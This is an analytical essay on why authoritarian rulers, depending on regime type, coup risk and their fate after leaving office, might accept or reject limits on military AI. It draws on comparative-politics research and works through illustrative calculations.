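# Regime survival and authoritarian willingness to accept AI arms control

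## What AI arms control would ask of an authoritarian ruler

AI arms control means any agreed limit on developing, deploying or using artificial intelligence for military purposes, or on building very capable AI systems. People who study arms control usually ask how a limit would affect a country, such as whether it would lower the risk of war, save money or leave a rival ahead. In an autocracy, the effect on the ruler also matters, and it can differ from the effect on the country. Letting foreign inspectors into a government's computing centres may make the country safer by reducing the risk of war. But the security service may use the same machines to watch the population, and the ruler may not want anyone to see how. Conversely, a ruler who keeps AI weapons away from generals he distrusts may feel safer while his army gets weaker.

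A ruler's fear of losing power can sometimes lead him to support arms control. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, mention the papal bans on the crossbow and early regulations on firearms as cases where leaders wanted to ban a weapon because it threatened their power.

### Four kinds of limit, and what each costs

Lamberth and Scharre think a total ban on military AI is unworkable because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and civilian engineers do most of the development. That leaves narrower limits, which differ a lot in how much a ruler would have to give up.

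The least demanding commitment is a pledge about conduct. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that makes this pledge gives up an option it may never have wanted, and outsiders cannot verify the pledge because they cannot see into its command system. A ruler who makes such decisions himself may even like the idea, because it amounts to a promise that the decision stays with him. Signing such a pledge is therefore weak evidence that a ruler would accept anything more demanding.

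Hotlines and incident notices would be harder for a ruler to accept because they risk embarrassment, though they wouldn't require giving up weapons. The nearest precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and safe distances. One navy might use a hotline to tell another that one of its own underwater drones had malfunctioned and strayed. Its government would have to reveal that a system had failed, and roughly where it had been operating. Someone would also have to tell the ruler first, which might not happen. Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist quoted in Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* (2025), points out that nobody working for Vladimir Putin wants to be the one to report that the war in Ukraine is going badly.

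With limits on weapons, a government gives up actual fighting power. The standard example is a ban on machines that select and attack people without a human order, which campaigners have sought at UN talks for over a decade. What the government would have to show is awkward, because a permitted drone and a banned one may differ only in their software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that negotiators could regulate things outsiders can observe, such as size, weight and payload, or else restrict computing hardware. (Whether anyone could check such limits well enough is a large problem of its own.)

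The most demanding kind of AI arms control is a limit on training very capable models. One version would bar developers from training a model with more than a set amount of compute, meaning specialised chips and the processing done on them, without the other parties' consent. Such a limit would reach far beyond the armed forces, because the government would have to restrain its own companies, disclose where its large data centres are and give some account of what runs in them. For an autocrat who relies on the same data centres for censorship and surveillance, this kind of arms control is the most likely to set the ruler's interests against the country's.

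### Types of autocracy

Rulers do not all face this calculation in the same form. The classification that most researchers start from is that of Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), who identified 280 autocratic regimes in existence between 1946 and 2010. They sorted them by asking who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces:

- in a dominant-party regime, a ruling party does;
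- in a military regime, the officer corps does, and other officers can restrain the one at the top;
- in a monarchy, a royal family does;
- in a personalist regime, control sits with one man and the narrow group around him.

The scheme also has small categories for oligarchies and for armies that rule from behind elected politicians, plus hybrids. A regime led by a general may not count as military, because Geddes and colleagues take it as a sign of personalist rule if he has jailed or killed the fellow officers who could have checked him.

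Regime categories are convenient, but power tends to accumulate gradually. Hun Sen spent more than three decades turning Cambodia from a country where the party had a large say into one where he held nearly all the power. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, therefore used dozens of features of dictatorships to estimate separate scales for party dominance, military rule and personalism, each of which can rise or fall from year to year. A regime can then score high on both party dominance and personalism. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, simply classify regimes as personalist or not in their work on economic growth, but they concede that this loses information and that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

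This matters for the four countries that come up most in arguments about AI limits.

Russia is the easy case to classify. In their 2018 Good Authority article *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman*, the political scientists Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright treated Putin as a clear example of personalist rule because he led no party, was running for president as an independent, and had a National Guard loyal to him alone.

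North Korea is nearly as clear a case of personalist rule. It has a conventional communist party, and early scholars compared it with other communist states, but later work emphasizes more how completely the Kim family has concentrated power. The Science Norway article lists it among the personalist dictatorships.

Iran doesn't fit neatly into the regime types listed by Geddes and colleagues, which include no category for clerical rule. They describe Iran as a theocracy under a clerical Supreme Leader, in which clergy and commanders of the Revolutionary Guard hold the main posts. They treat the 1979 revolution as a break between two very different autocracies, the shah's monarchy and the clerical regime that replaced it. Within the clerical regime, though, the office of Supreme Leader passed from Ruhollah Khomeini to Ali Khamenei without any change in the rules about who could rise to the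 top, which suggests more structure than a purely personal regime would have.

Scholars disagree about whether China has become a personalist dictatorship, and its choices about AI matter more than those of any other autocracy. When the Communist Party abolished presidential term limits in 2018, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright judged that Xi was near the threshold of personalist dictatorship but had not crossed it. Loyalty to him decided who got high office, and he largely controlled appointments to the security apparatus, but he had no armed force of his own, and his officials had come up through a party where competence still counted. Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, wrote that "Personalistic rule is back." By 2025, Blattman and colleagues wrote that both Xi and Putin had systematically removed checks on their power, though they added that Russia's autocracy had never been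 as institutionalised as China's. The Science Norway article also classifies China as a personalist dictatorship, while noting that it is still formally a communist party dictatorship.

In January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the country's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*. This left only Xi and one general on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. More than 100 senior officers had been purged or gone missing since 2022. An essay in the Journal of Democracy interprets the purges as a drive toward personalist dictatorship and absolute obedience. An article in the China Leadership Monitor interprets them as a sign of how little the military bureaucracy had heeded Xi's earlier orders, and concludes that he still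 lacks "absolute leadership" over the army.

Part of the disagreement arises because people are measuring different things. *China's 'Historical Resolution' celebrating Xi Jinping* (Jadeja, 2022) reports that an index of how far a government portrays its leader as extraordinary neared its Mao-era level in 2017. That index measures propaganda, and whether the army carries out orders is a separate question. For arms control, the relevant question is the narrower one of whether anyone around Xi could stop him from signing a limit or punish him for signing one. After January 2026, it is hard to name the officers who could. The party is still there, though, and it would be a mistake to treat China as simply a larger Russia.

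### How rulers lose power

A ruler weighing an AI limit has to consider three ways he could be forced out: foreigners can defeat or invade his country, insiders can remove him, or the population can rise against him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted how often each happened to authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by anything other than natural death or a constitutional process. He could establish how 303 of them lost office.

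| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts every removal by an insider as a coup, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, so not every case in the top row was a military takeover.

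A dictator has more reason to worry about foreign armies than the table suggests, because the bottom row covers only rulers whom foreigners themselves removed. If officers depose a ruler because he has just lost a war, he belongs in the top row, with those removed by colleagues, even though the war led to his fall. The mix of threats also seems to change as a ruler becomes more dominant. Svolik argues that a few autocrats gather so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them, and that such men usually leave office some other way. A foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. For a highly personalist ruler, then, foreign attack and revolt probably make up a bigger share of the remaining danger than they do in the table.

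Revolt has also become a more common way for autocrats to lose power. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, extends Svolik's data to 2012. Military coups fell from almost half of autocrats' exits in the 1960s and 1970s to under 10 percent in the last decade covered, while exits amid revolt rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War. These percentages are not comparable with the table, because they count only military coups as coups and include leaders who died in office or left under constitutional rules. Insider removals of all kinds still outnumbered revolts. Even so, a ruler today has more reason to fear crowds than his predecessors had, which affects how he will see any limit on surveillance.

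A ruler's risk of being ousted also depends on the type of regime. Geddes and colleagues put the chance in a given year at roughly 16 to 20 percent for a military dictator and about 5 percent for a monarch. In military regimes, the leader often falls and the regime carries on under another officer. In personalist regimes, leaders and regimes fall at similar rates because the regime usually collapses when its leader falls. Insiders in these regimes therefore have their own reasons to care about what the leader signs.

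Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, is the best-known attempt to explain what those insiders can demand. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller group within it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy both are large, in a monarchy both are small, and in a one-party state the selectorate is large while the coalition is small. Backers' bargaining power depends on the ratio of coalition to selectorate. If a ruler needs 100 backers out of a million candidates, he can replace any of them, and each backer stays loyal for modest pay because he knows he would have little chance of a place in the next ruler's coalition. If the ruler needs 100 out of 300, the backers can bargain. A leader with a small coalition can also cheaply reward supporters with private goods such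 as posts and contracts, while one with a large coalition has to offer things that benefit everyone. A lower risk of war is a shared benefit and a weapons contract is a private one, so the theory implies that a small-coalition ruler gains less at home from an AI limit. One good objection, from Frantz and Ezrow's *The Politics of Dictatorship* (2011), is that in most dictatorships nobody can say who the selectorate is. Another, from Geddes and colleagues, is that a junta and a strongman's regime may have identical ratios, although officers in a junta can restrain their leader far more.

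### The rival explanation

Many scholars would say that all this is secondary, and that governments of every kind reject limits because of relative power and mistrust. The historical record gives that view a lot of support. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states resist controls on any weapon with high military value, however horrible it is. Most of the world has given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering. They also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always responded with violations of its own. By these standards, AI is a poor candidate for limits. Its military value could be very large, many countries and companies have it, and rivals cannot easily see what the other side's software does.

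Democracies also reject limits on weapons. The United States has opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and in 2021 proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. It never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Elected leaders also don't always face tighter domestic constraints than autocrats. Hyde and Saunders, in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (2020), accept recent findings that the constraints can be similar, though they argue that the default level is generally higher in democracies and that autocrats cannot raise theirs as easily.

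Most refusals of AI limits are consistent with both regime survival and power and mistrust as explanations, so counting refusals will not settle much. Cases where the two explanations predict different behavior are more useful. If power and mistrust fully explain a ruler's choices, he should have no special objection to a limit that binds his rivals equally and does not weaken him against them, even if it exposes his domestic surveillance. He also should not volunteer for a limit that weakens his army just because it constrains his generals. If a government's position on AI limits changed as its ruler gained personal power, while the military balance stayed roughly the same, that would also suggest that regime survival matters.

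## Defeat in war, life after office and the ruler's calculation

An AI limit can make a country safer by lowering the chance that it fights a war or loses one. How much that matters to the ruler personally depends on what defeat would do to him, and the consequences for rulers vary widely. Hideki Tojo, Japan's prime minister for most of the Pacific War, was hanged in 1948. Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War in 1991 and governed Iraq for another twelve years. Research findings on autocrats and defeat look contradictory at first, and much of the contradiction seems to come from how scholars classify autocrats.

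### Why a leader's own prospects affect what he concedes

War destroys lives and property, so there should nearly always be some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. Theories of war often start from the question of why governments sometimes fail to find one. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, look for part of the explanation in the leader's private interests. In their formal model, a leader concedes less to keep the peace when his hold on office depends more on the international outcome and when he expects to fare worse after losing office.

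A leader's survival in office should depend more on the outcome of a war where leaders rise and fall by force. Voters can remove a prime minister easily and safely whether or not the army has just won a war. A dictator stays in power partly because removing him would be difficult and dangerous, and a lost war can change that by wrecking the forces that protect him.

A stripped-down version, much simpler than their own model, shows how the two conditions combine. Suppose that a ruler cares about keeping office, which is worth V to him, and that life after office is worth F. A war would also cost him k personally, in money and danger. Every extra unit of the disputed stakes that he brings home raises his chance of keeping office by a. If he settles for d less than he could expect to get by fighting, he gives up a × d × (V − F), and he will settle as long as that is smaller than k. So the most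 he will concede is:

d = k / (a × (V − F))

If k = 0.05, a = 0.5 and V = 1 (invented numbers), a ruler who expects a quiet retirement (F = 0.5) will concede up to 0.20 of the stakes, while one who expects prison or execution (F = −1) will concede at most 0.05. Doubling a would halve both figures.

Debs and Goemans report that their theory correctly predicts how often different kinds of non-democratic regime are involved in wars. They also conclude that a democratic leader's tenure depends less on how a war turns out than a dictator's does. Democratic leaders should therefore be more willing and able to avoid war, especially with one another, which would help to explain why democracies rarely fight each other.

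If winning or losing a war affects whether an autocrat stays in office, he has a strong personal interest in any weapon that might decide one. But causation may also run the other way, because a ruler who is secure at home can wait for a war he expects to win. A victor who stays in office for a long time might therefore have lasted as long without the victory.

The model applies most directly to AI limits that work as concessions, such as a cap on training runs that would freeze one country's developers behind another's. A ruler whose tenure depends on relative strength would strongly resist such a cap. An equal limit that made war less likely for both sides would not weaken his bargaining position, and the more he fears defeat, the more he should want it. Both kinds of limit can come up in the same negotiation, and the two governments may well disagree about which kind they are discussing.

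### Life after office

The other quantity in the formula is F, the value of life after power. Debs and Goemans find that democratic leaders do relatively well after leaving office, which makes defeat less frightening for them. An autocrat's fate depends heavily on how he loses power. In *Which Way Out*, Goemans (2008) distinguishes leaders who lose office through ill health, in the regular manner, or irregularly, for instance in a coup. He finds that the manner of exit significantly affects what happens to them afterward, and objects that most research treats leaders as if they cared only about the probability of losing office.

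Some figures for one region show how wide the gap can be. Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, an exchange among five scholars about a book by the political scientist Jessica Weeks, include a count that Goemans made of South American leaders. Between 1945 and 1982, 121 of them lost office. About 60 percent went in a regular manner, and only around a tenth of those suffered any punishment, always exile. Roughly 38 percent went irregularly, and about three quarters of those met with severe punishment. Exile was again the most common kind, at 52 percent, against 15 percent for prison and 2 percent for death. (The remaining few leaders retired because of ill health.)

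A ruler who thinks about defeat has to consider who would remove him afterwards and what they would do with him. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, he got a pension and a house outside Moscow, and he died in 1971. The party was still in charge and had little to fear from him. A personalist ruler has worse prospects because, as Geddes and colleagues found, his regime usually collapses when he falls. His successors are then likely to be people he persecuted or fought, and his own camp may be unable to protect him.

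Foreign governments also have some influence over F. Idi Amin lost a war to Tanzania in 1979 and lived in exile, mostly in Saudi Arabia, until his death in 2003. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria handed him over three years later and an international court convicted him of war crimes. The International Criminal Court has had a warrant for Putin's arrest since March 2023, which narrows the list of countries where he could retire. A bargain with a ruler could in principle include safe exile, but after Taylor's case the ruler would have good reason to doubt the offer. Qaddafi's death in 2011, eight years after he gave up his nuclear programme, casts similar doubt on promises not to attack.

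### Rulers who lose wars and stay

Debs and Goemans sort dictators into civilians, soldiers and monarchs, with no personalist category. Their scheme would count both Stalin and Khrushchev as civilians, although Stalin had his colleagues shot and Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out.

Weeks's classification separates them. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the book that Reiter and colleagues discuss, she asks whether anyone around the ruler can hold him to account, and whether the people who matter are civilians or officers. That gives four types:

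- a machine, where civilian insiders can remove the ruler, such as the Soviet Union under Khrushchev;
- a junta, where officers can remove him, such as Argentina in the early 1980s;
- a boss, a civilian whom no group can remove, such as Stalin or Saddam Hussein;
- a strongman, an officer whom no group can remove, such as Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt in Weeks's view.

Bosses and strongmen are both personalist rulers. Weeks found that they started more military disputes than democracies or machines did and were more likely to lose their wars, but were far more likely than constrained rulers to stay in power after losing. Machines started disputes and won wars about as often as democracies did. Her explanation, also given in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012), is that personalist regimes cannot reliably restrain or remove a leader who is too fond of force. She adds that the men who reach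 the top of such regimes tend to have personal traits that make them more likely to use it. In machines and juntas, insiders can punish a ruler for a failed war or for backing down after a public threat.

This is compatible with Debs and Goemans's conclusion that war outcomes matter more for the tenure of non-democratic leaders than for that of democratic ones. An average over all non-democrats includes both rulers whose colleagues can remove them and rulers whose colleagues can't. Some of the effect probably also comes from crushing defeats, since a foreign army that takes the capital removes a ruler whether or not his colleagues could. Saddam Hussein illustrates both points. He stayed in power after his defeat in 1991, when the coalition stopped short of Baghdad, and lost power in 2003, when American troops took the city.

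The two theories are harder to reconcile on bargaining. In the simplified formula above, a ruler whose office does not depend on the outcome has a low a, so he should be easy to make a deal with. Yet Weeks finds that such rulers start more disputes. The likeliest explanation is that their k is also low, since they bear few of the costs of war themselves. In her reply to the reviewers, Weeks argues that the range of acceptable settlements shrinks when a leader is relatively immune to the costs of fighting or losing, gets private benefits from war, or misjudges his chances of winning. Her data on who starts disputes suggest that these effects outweigh such a ruler's freedom to concede.

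A personalist ruler can probably sign a limit on AI weapons without being punished for any defeat that follows. He also has less reason to sign, because reducing the risk of defeat matters less to a ruler who expects to survive it.

### How far to trust the evidence on personalists

The evidence on bosses and strongmen is fairly good, but the evidence on the regimes they are compared with is thinner. Juntas lost three of their eight wars in Weeks's data. Alex Weisiger, one of the reviewers in Reiter and colleagues, points out that four of the eight are Japan's, and that Weeks counts only the Pacific War as a Japanese defeat and the others as draws. If the war in China and the border war with the Soviet Union at Nomonhan also counted as defeats, juntas would have lost five of eight, about as bad as the personalists' record.

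The four types also leave out nearly 60 percent of non-democratic country-years. Weisiger counts 627 country-years of machines, 584 of strongmen, 548 of bosses and 294 of juntas, against 1,475 of new and unstable regimes and 1,446 of other stable non-democracies. The excluded cases include the Gulf monarchies and Iran since 1979, though Weisiger thinks Iran could plausibly count as a machine because its clerics form an audience that holds leaders to account.

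He also raises a problem that bears on China. By his rough count, over 60 percent of the machine country-years belong to communist states, so these governments may have avoided risky wars because they believed that history was on their side, rather than because a politburo was watching the leader. His preliminary check suggested otherwise, since non-communist machines, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party, seemed to be driving the result, but he did not consider the question settled.

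Weeks generally codes China after 1976 as a machine. In his introduction to the roundtable, Dan Reiter concluded that, if she is right, China should be unlikely to start dangerous military disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. He wrote that in January 2016, two years before the party abolished presidential term limits and a decade before the investigation of Zhang Youxia. If Xi's rule has moved some way from machine toward boss since then, Weeks's theory implies that he would now be safer after a defeat and readier to risk one. Treating China as a constrained regime in arms control talks would then mean relying on insiders who may no longer have the power to object.

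Egypt shows how hard it can be to tell whether a ruler is unconstrained. Weeks codes Nasser as a strongman, and Nasser did stay in power after Israel routed his army in 1967. But Alexander Downes, drawing on work by Risa Brooks, argues that Nasser was competing for power with his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, who controlled the intelligence agencies and blocked Nasser's attempts to take over officer appointments. Amer sent troops into Sinai without consulting Nasser, and the intelligence agencies were so busy spying on Nasser and his allies that they knew little about the Israeli military. Nasser survived the defeat by purging his rivals in the army and bringing it under his control. Weeks accepts that Egypt is difficult to code and leaves the decision to country experts.

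A ruler in Nasser's position before 1967 would make a poor partner for an AI agreement even if he wanted one, because he could promise to keep certain systems out of service without knowing what his army had deployed.

Croco and Weeks (2016), in *War outcomes and leader tenure*, try to settle whether democrats or autocrats are punished more for losing a war. They think both sides of the argument have neglected whether people blame the leader for taking the country into the war and whether its institutions leave him vulnerable to removal. They expect a leader's tenure to depend on the war's outcome when he is both culpable and vulnerable. A leader who inherited the war has a better excuse, and a personalist dictator may be entirely to blame but hard to remove.

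A change of ruler may create an opening for arms control, because a new ruler is less culpable for existing policies. Stalin had backed the war in Korea and let the truce talks drag on. He died in March 1953, his successors decided within weeks to end the war, and the armistice followed in July. A new ruler who inherited an AI weapons programme might find it similarly easy to bargain away, because abandoning it would not mean admitting that he had been wrong. But a ruler who signs an AI limit becomes culpable for it, and if his country then lost a war, insiders who could remove him could easily blame the defeat on the limit.

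### Gambling for resurrection

The argument so far assumes that a ruler choosing between war and peace is fairly secure in office. Rulers who are already losing their hold on office can behave very differently. Political scientists call it "gambling for resurrection" when a leader starts a war, or keeps fighting one he is losing, because peace would end his rule and a lucky victory might save it.

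Suppose, using invented numbers, that making peace now would give a ruler an 80 percent chance of losing office. If he fights on, he has a 30 percent chance of turning the war around, which would cut that risk to 10 percent, and a 70 percent chance of total defeat, after which he would certainly fall. His overall risk if he fights on is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1, or 73 percent, so fighting on is better for him even though his country will probably be ruined. If peace carried only a 20 percent risk, he would be much better off making peace.

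A ruler can be punished only so much, so one who already expects the worst loses little more from a catastrophe. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans develop this idea in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011). They argue that fighting offers little to a leader who expects to leave office in the ordinary way, but that a leader who expects a violent overthrow has little left to lose. Goemans had already applied similar reasoning to the First World War in *War and Punishment* (2000), arguing that Germany's leaders held out for large gains as their prospects got worse because they expected a compromise peace to ruin them at home.

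In Reiter and colleagues, Goemans disputes Weeks's view that insiders who can punish a ruler restrain him. He replies that if the threat of punishment is high in peacetime, their presence might push the ruler into wars he would otherwise have avoided. He also objects that regime type, unlike the danger a ruler faces at home, is mostly constant from year to year, so it cannot explain why the same regime stays at peace in one year and attacks in another.

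They disagree most sharply about General Leopoldo Galtieri, who took over Argentina's junta in December 1981, invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and fell from power days after losing them in June. Goemans thinks Galtieri feared being overthrown by the navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, who had backed his rise on condition that the junta break the deadlock over the islands. He uses the South American figures on exile and prison to help show that Galtieri had a lot to fear.

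Weeks agrees that Anaya's wishes mattered, since he was an important member of the audience Galtieri had to satisfy, but she denies that the war was a desperate gamble. Members of the junta had wanted it before they came to power, she found no sign that Galtieri thought it hopeless, and juntas in the region had usually not punished their deposed members severely. Galtieri did go to prison for having invaded, but only after democracy returned. Weisiger adds that Argentina's leaders had reasons for optimism at the time, because British officials had said in secret talks that they would cede the islands if the inhabitants agreed, and because retaking them would require landings thousands of miles from Britain.

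Weeks's account of Galtieri seems more convincing than Goemans's. Goemans's figures cover every South American leader who lost office, including civilian presidents overthrown by armies, but a general pushed out by fellow generals is in less danger. Galtieri had just pushed out his own predecessor, Roberto Viola, who came to no great harm while the officers still ruled. The general mechanism doesn't depend on this one case, though, and in both accounts Galtieri would have been in trouble with Anaya if he had done nothing.

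Gambling for resurrection makes AI limits harder to sustain in wartime. A ruler in that position wants a small chance of a dramatic reversal, and an untested weapon may offer one because nobody knows how well it will work. A rule that a human must approve each strike, or a ban on some kind of autonomous drone, would forbid the gamble when he most wants to take it. Rivals can foresee this, so they have reason to doubt an agreement signed by a ruler who is secure today if they think he might be fighting for his life in a few years.

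### A worked example

The following calculation combines these factors for a single AI limit. All the numbers are invented to show which quantities matter and how they trade off against each other.

Suppose that a ruler faces three separate risks over the next five years: x, that foreign defeat ends his rule; c, that a coup does; and r, that an uprising does. His chance of still being in office at the end is:

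S = (1 − x)(1 − c)(1 − r)

Keeping office is worth V and losing it is worth F, so his prospects are worth S × V + (1 − S) × F, which is the same as F + S × (V − F). A limit changes S. It may also come with a side payment, such as trade or technology. He accepts if the side payment exceeds:

(S without the deal − S with the deal) × (V − F)

If the deal raises his chance of survival, this quantity is negative and he accepts without payment. Suppose that without a deal x = 0.10, c = 0.10 and r = 0.05. The limit cuts x to 0.06 by making war less likely. But it also annoys generals who wanted the weapons and contractors who wanted to sell them, which raises the risk of a coup.

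| Situation | x | c | r | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.770 |
| Deal, party ruler | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.786 |
| Deal, personalist ruler | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.750 |
| Deal, party ruler, rival cheats undetected | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.719 |

The party ruler's coup risk rises only a little, to 0.12, and he accepts. The personalist ruler's risk rises to 0.16, and he refuses unless someone compensates him. The difference rests on the assumption that a personalist keeps a small circle loyal with posts and contracts, so cancelling a weapons programme hurts the people he most depends on. With these numbers, any ruler would accept if his coup risk stayed below about 0.138.

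The payment needed to persuade the personalist depends on what he expects after office. If office is worth V = 1 to him and he expects a tolerable exile (F = 0.5), the payment has to exceed 0.010, or 1 percent of the value of office. If he expects to die in prison (F = −1), it has to exceed 0.039, about four times as much.

A dreadful fate after office can also make a deal more attractive. For the party ruler, whose chance of survival goes up, the gain from signing is 0.008 if F = 0.5 and 0.033 if F = −1. Fear of what comes after office makes a ruler care more about every change in his chances of survival, so it strengthens both his support for a limit that protects him and his resistance to one that doesn't.

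Weeks's finding about defeat changes the result considerably. Suppose a ruler can expect to survive half of the defeats that would topple someone else, so that x is 0.05 without a deal and 0.03 with one. For the personalist, S now falls from 0.812 to 0.774 if he signs, and the payment he needs roughly doubles, to 0.019 or 0.076 depending on his fate. Even a ruler whose coup risk rises only to 0.12 would now narrowly refuse, because defeat is less likely to topple him and the limit therefore protects him less.

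Other small changes can also lead a ruler to reject the deal. If the limit covered computing centres that the police use, and the party ruler's risk of an uprising rose from 0.05 to 0.07, his gain would disappear. A ruler already in trouble at home would also be harder to persuade. If the limit raised his coup risk from 0.60 to 0.62, his chance of survival would fall slightly, from 0.342 to 0.339, although the same two-point rise did not deter the secure party ruler.

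The last row of the table covers mistrust between countries. If the rival cheats without being caught and builds the weapons that the party ruler has given up, the ruler's risk from foreign defeat rises to 0.14, higher than with no deal, and his chance of survival falls to 0.719. If he thinks the probability of this is q, his overall chance is q × 0.719 + (1 − q) × 0.786, which is lower than the 0.770 he has with no deal once q passes about 24 percent. So a ruler with no special domestic reason to refuse would still refuse if he thought there was a one-in-four chance of being cheated. A democratic leader with the same worry would face the same problem, and people who explain failed arms control by mistrust could fairly say that this row matters most.

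### What the calculation leaves out

The three risks are not independent, although multiplying them together assumes that they are. Galtieri's fellow officers removed him because he had lost a war. If defeat tends to cause coups, a limit that makes defeat less likely also lowers c, so the deal is better for the ruler than the table indicates.

The formula also assumes that the ruler knows his own risks. Goemans remarks in Reiter and colleagues that bosses decide in such isolation that bad news may never get past the sycophants around them. A ruler who wrongly thinks his army is excellent will set x close to zero and see no point in a limit. He could also make the opposite error if his officers exaggerate a rival's progress in AI to get a bigger budget.

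The example treats the value of staying in office, V, as fixed, but AI might change it. A ruler who believes AI will let him govern for life without depending on anyone will put a high value on staying in office long enough to get it, and may refuse limits that look harmless over five years. The calculation also leaves out anything he wants besides office. Some rulers care about their country's safety or their place in history, and a few have stepped down when they could have stayed.

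The most serious weakness is the figure for coup risk, which is pure assumption yet determines which rulers accept. Research on war and tenure gives some idea of which rulers have most to fear from defeat, but it is much harder to say what happens to a ruler who denies his generals a weapon they want. Khrushchev announced in January 1960 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 1.2 million men, which angered many officers, and the army did nothing to save him when his colleagues moved against him in 1964. But his colleagues had many other complaints, including the harvests and the Cuban missile crisis, so nobody can say how much the cuts contributed to his fall.

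## Coups, loyalty and the automation of force

The worked example assumed that a ruler who denies his generals the weapons they want runs a higher risk of a coup. Giving them the weapons is dangerous too, because armed forces strong enough to protect him are usually strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. AI weapons could affect it by changing how many people a ruler has to trust, and which people.

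### When a strong army stays loyal

The risk that the army will intervene in politics depends partly on how much the ruler needs it. Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, considers rulers who face organised and possibly violent mass opposition that only the army can defeat, which lets officers demand more autonomy. He predicts that military intervention is most likely when the mass threat is moderate, and his data support this. A plausible reason is that a ruler with little to fear from mass opposition can do without the officers' help, while a desperate one meets their demands before they intervene.

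McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, point out that a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model, an army of strength s could fight a palace guard of strength 1 or an outside threat of strength T. (The army's strength is its resources multiplied by its commander's competence.) It beats the guard with probability s/(s + 1) and the threat with probability s/(s + T). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal as long as:

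b × s/(s + T) ≥ s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c

A general who stages a coup must defeat both the ruler and the threat and bear the cost of the coup, while a loyal general has to defeat only the threat. In their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set the reward for loyalty (b) at 0.25 and the cost of a coup (c) at 0.30. A general with an army of strength 3 facing a threat of strength 1 then gets 0.19 from loyalty and 0.26 from a coup, so he rebels. If the threat is 4, he gets 0.11 from loyalty and only 0.02 from a coup, so he stays loyal. The strongest army the ruler can safely allow is about 2.2 against the weaker threat and 4.5 against the stronger one.

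The problem arises when the general knows how serious the threat is and the ruler doesn't. A ruler who overestimates the threat will give the general enough resources for a coup, while one who underestimates it will have an army that is loyal but loses. McMahon and Slantchev therefore expect coups to be most likely during long periods of peace, when the two men's estimates can diverge, and least likely during long wars. Talmadge and Piplani (2016) found in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* that coup risk does fall during prolonged wars between states, but they give a different explanation, which is that war closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups.

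In this model, an agreement that reduced the external threat could make generals more likely to rebel. The general with an army of strength 3 was loyal when the threat was 4 but rebelled when it was 1. A ruler who expected an AI agreement to reduce tensions would therefore want to weaken his army at the same time, and a limit on its AI weapons would help him do that.

AI also makes threats harder to judge, so the ruler depends more on his officers' estimates. McMahon and Slantchev find that the guardianship dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate gets closer to the army's. Exchanging information with a rival government would give him a second source.

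### What coup-proofing does to an army

Coup-proofing is what rulers do to make a coup harder. A successful coup needs officers who want one, can plan it without the secret police noticing, and command enough troops near the capital to win. Rulers try to prevent each of these conditions.

Authoritarian rulers promote relatives, clients and members of favoured groups, and pay the army well, so that fewer officers want a coup. Saddam Hussein, for example, drew heavily on his own Sunni Arab minority. Rulers also restrict communication between branches, move officers around and plant informers to make coups harder to plan. To make it harder for a coup to succeed, they build a second armed force that answers to them separately, which researchers call counterbalancing. Saddam's Republican Guard and Putin's National Guard are examples.

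These measures seem to work, at least partly. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (Powell 2012) used worldwide data from 1961 to 2000 and found that both counterbalancing and generous funding deter coups. But the evidence on counterbalancing is disputed. *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster 2015) revisited the question because another study had found no effect on either attempts or outcomes. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin argues that rival forces make coups more likely to fail, but that creating a new force can provoke an attempt by officers who see their position weakening.

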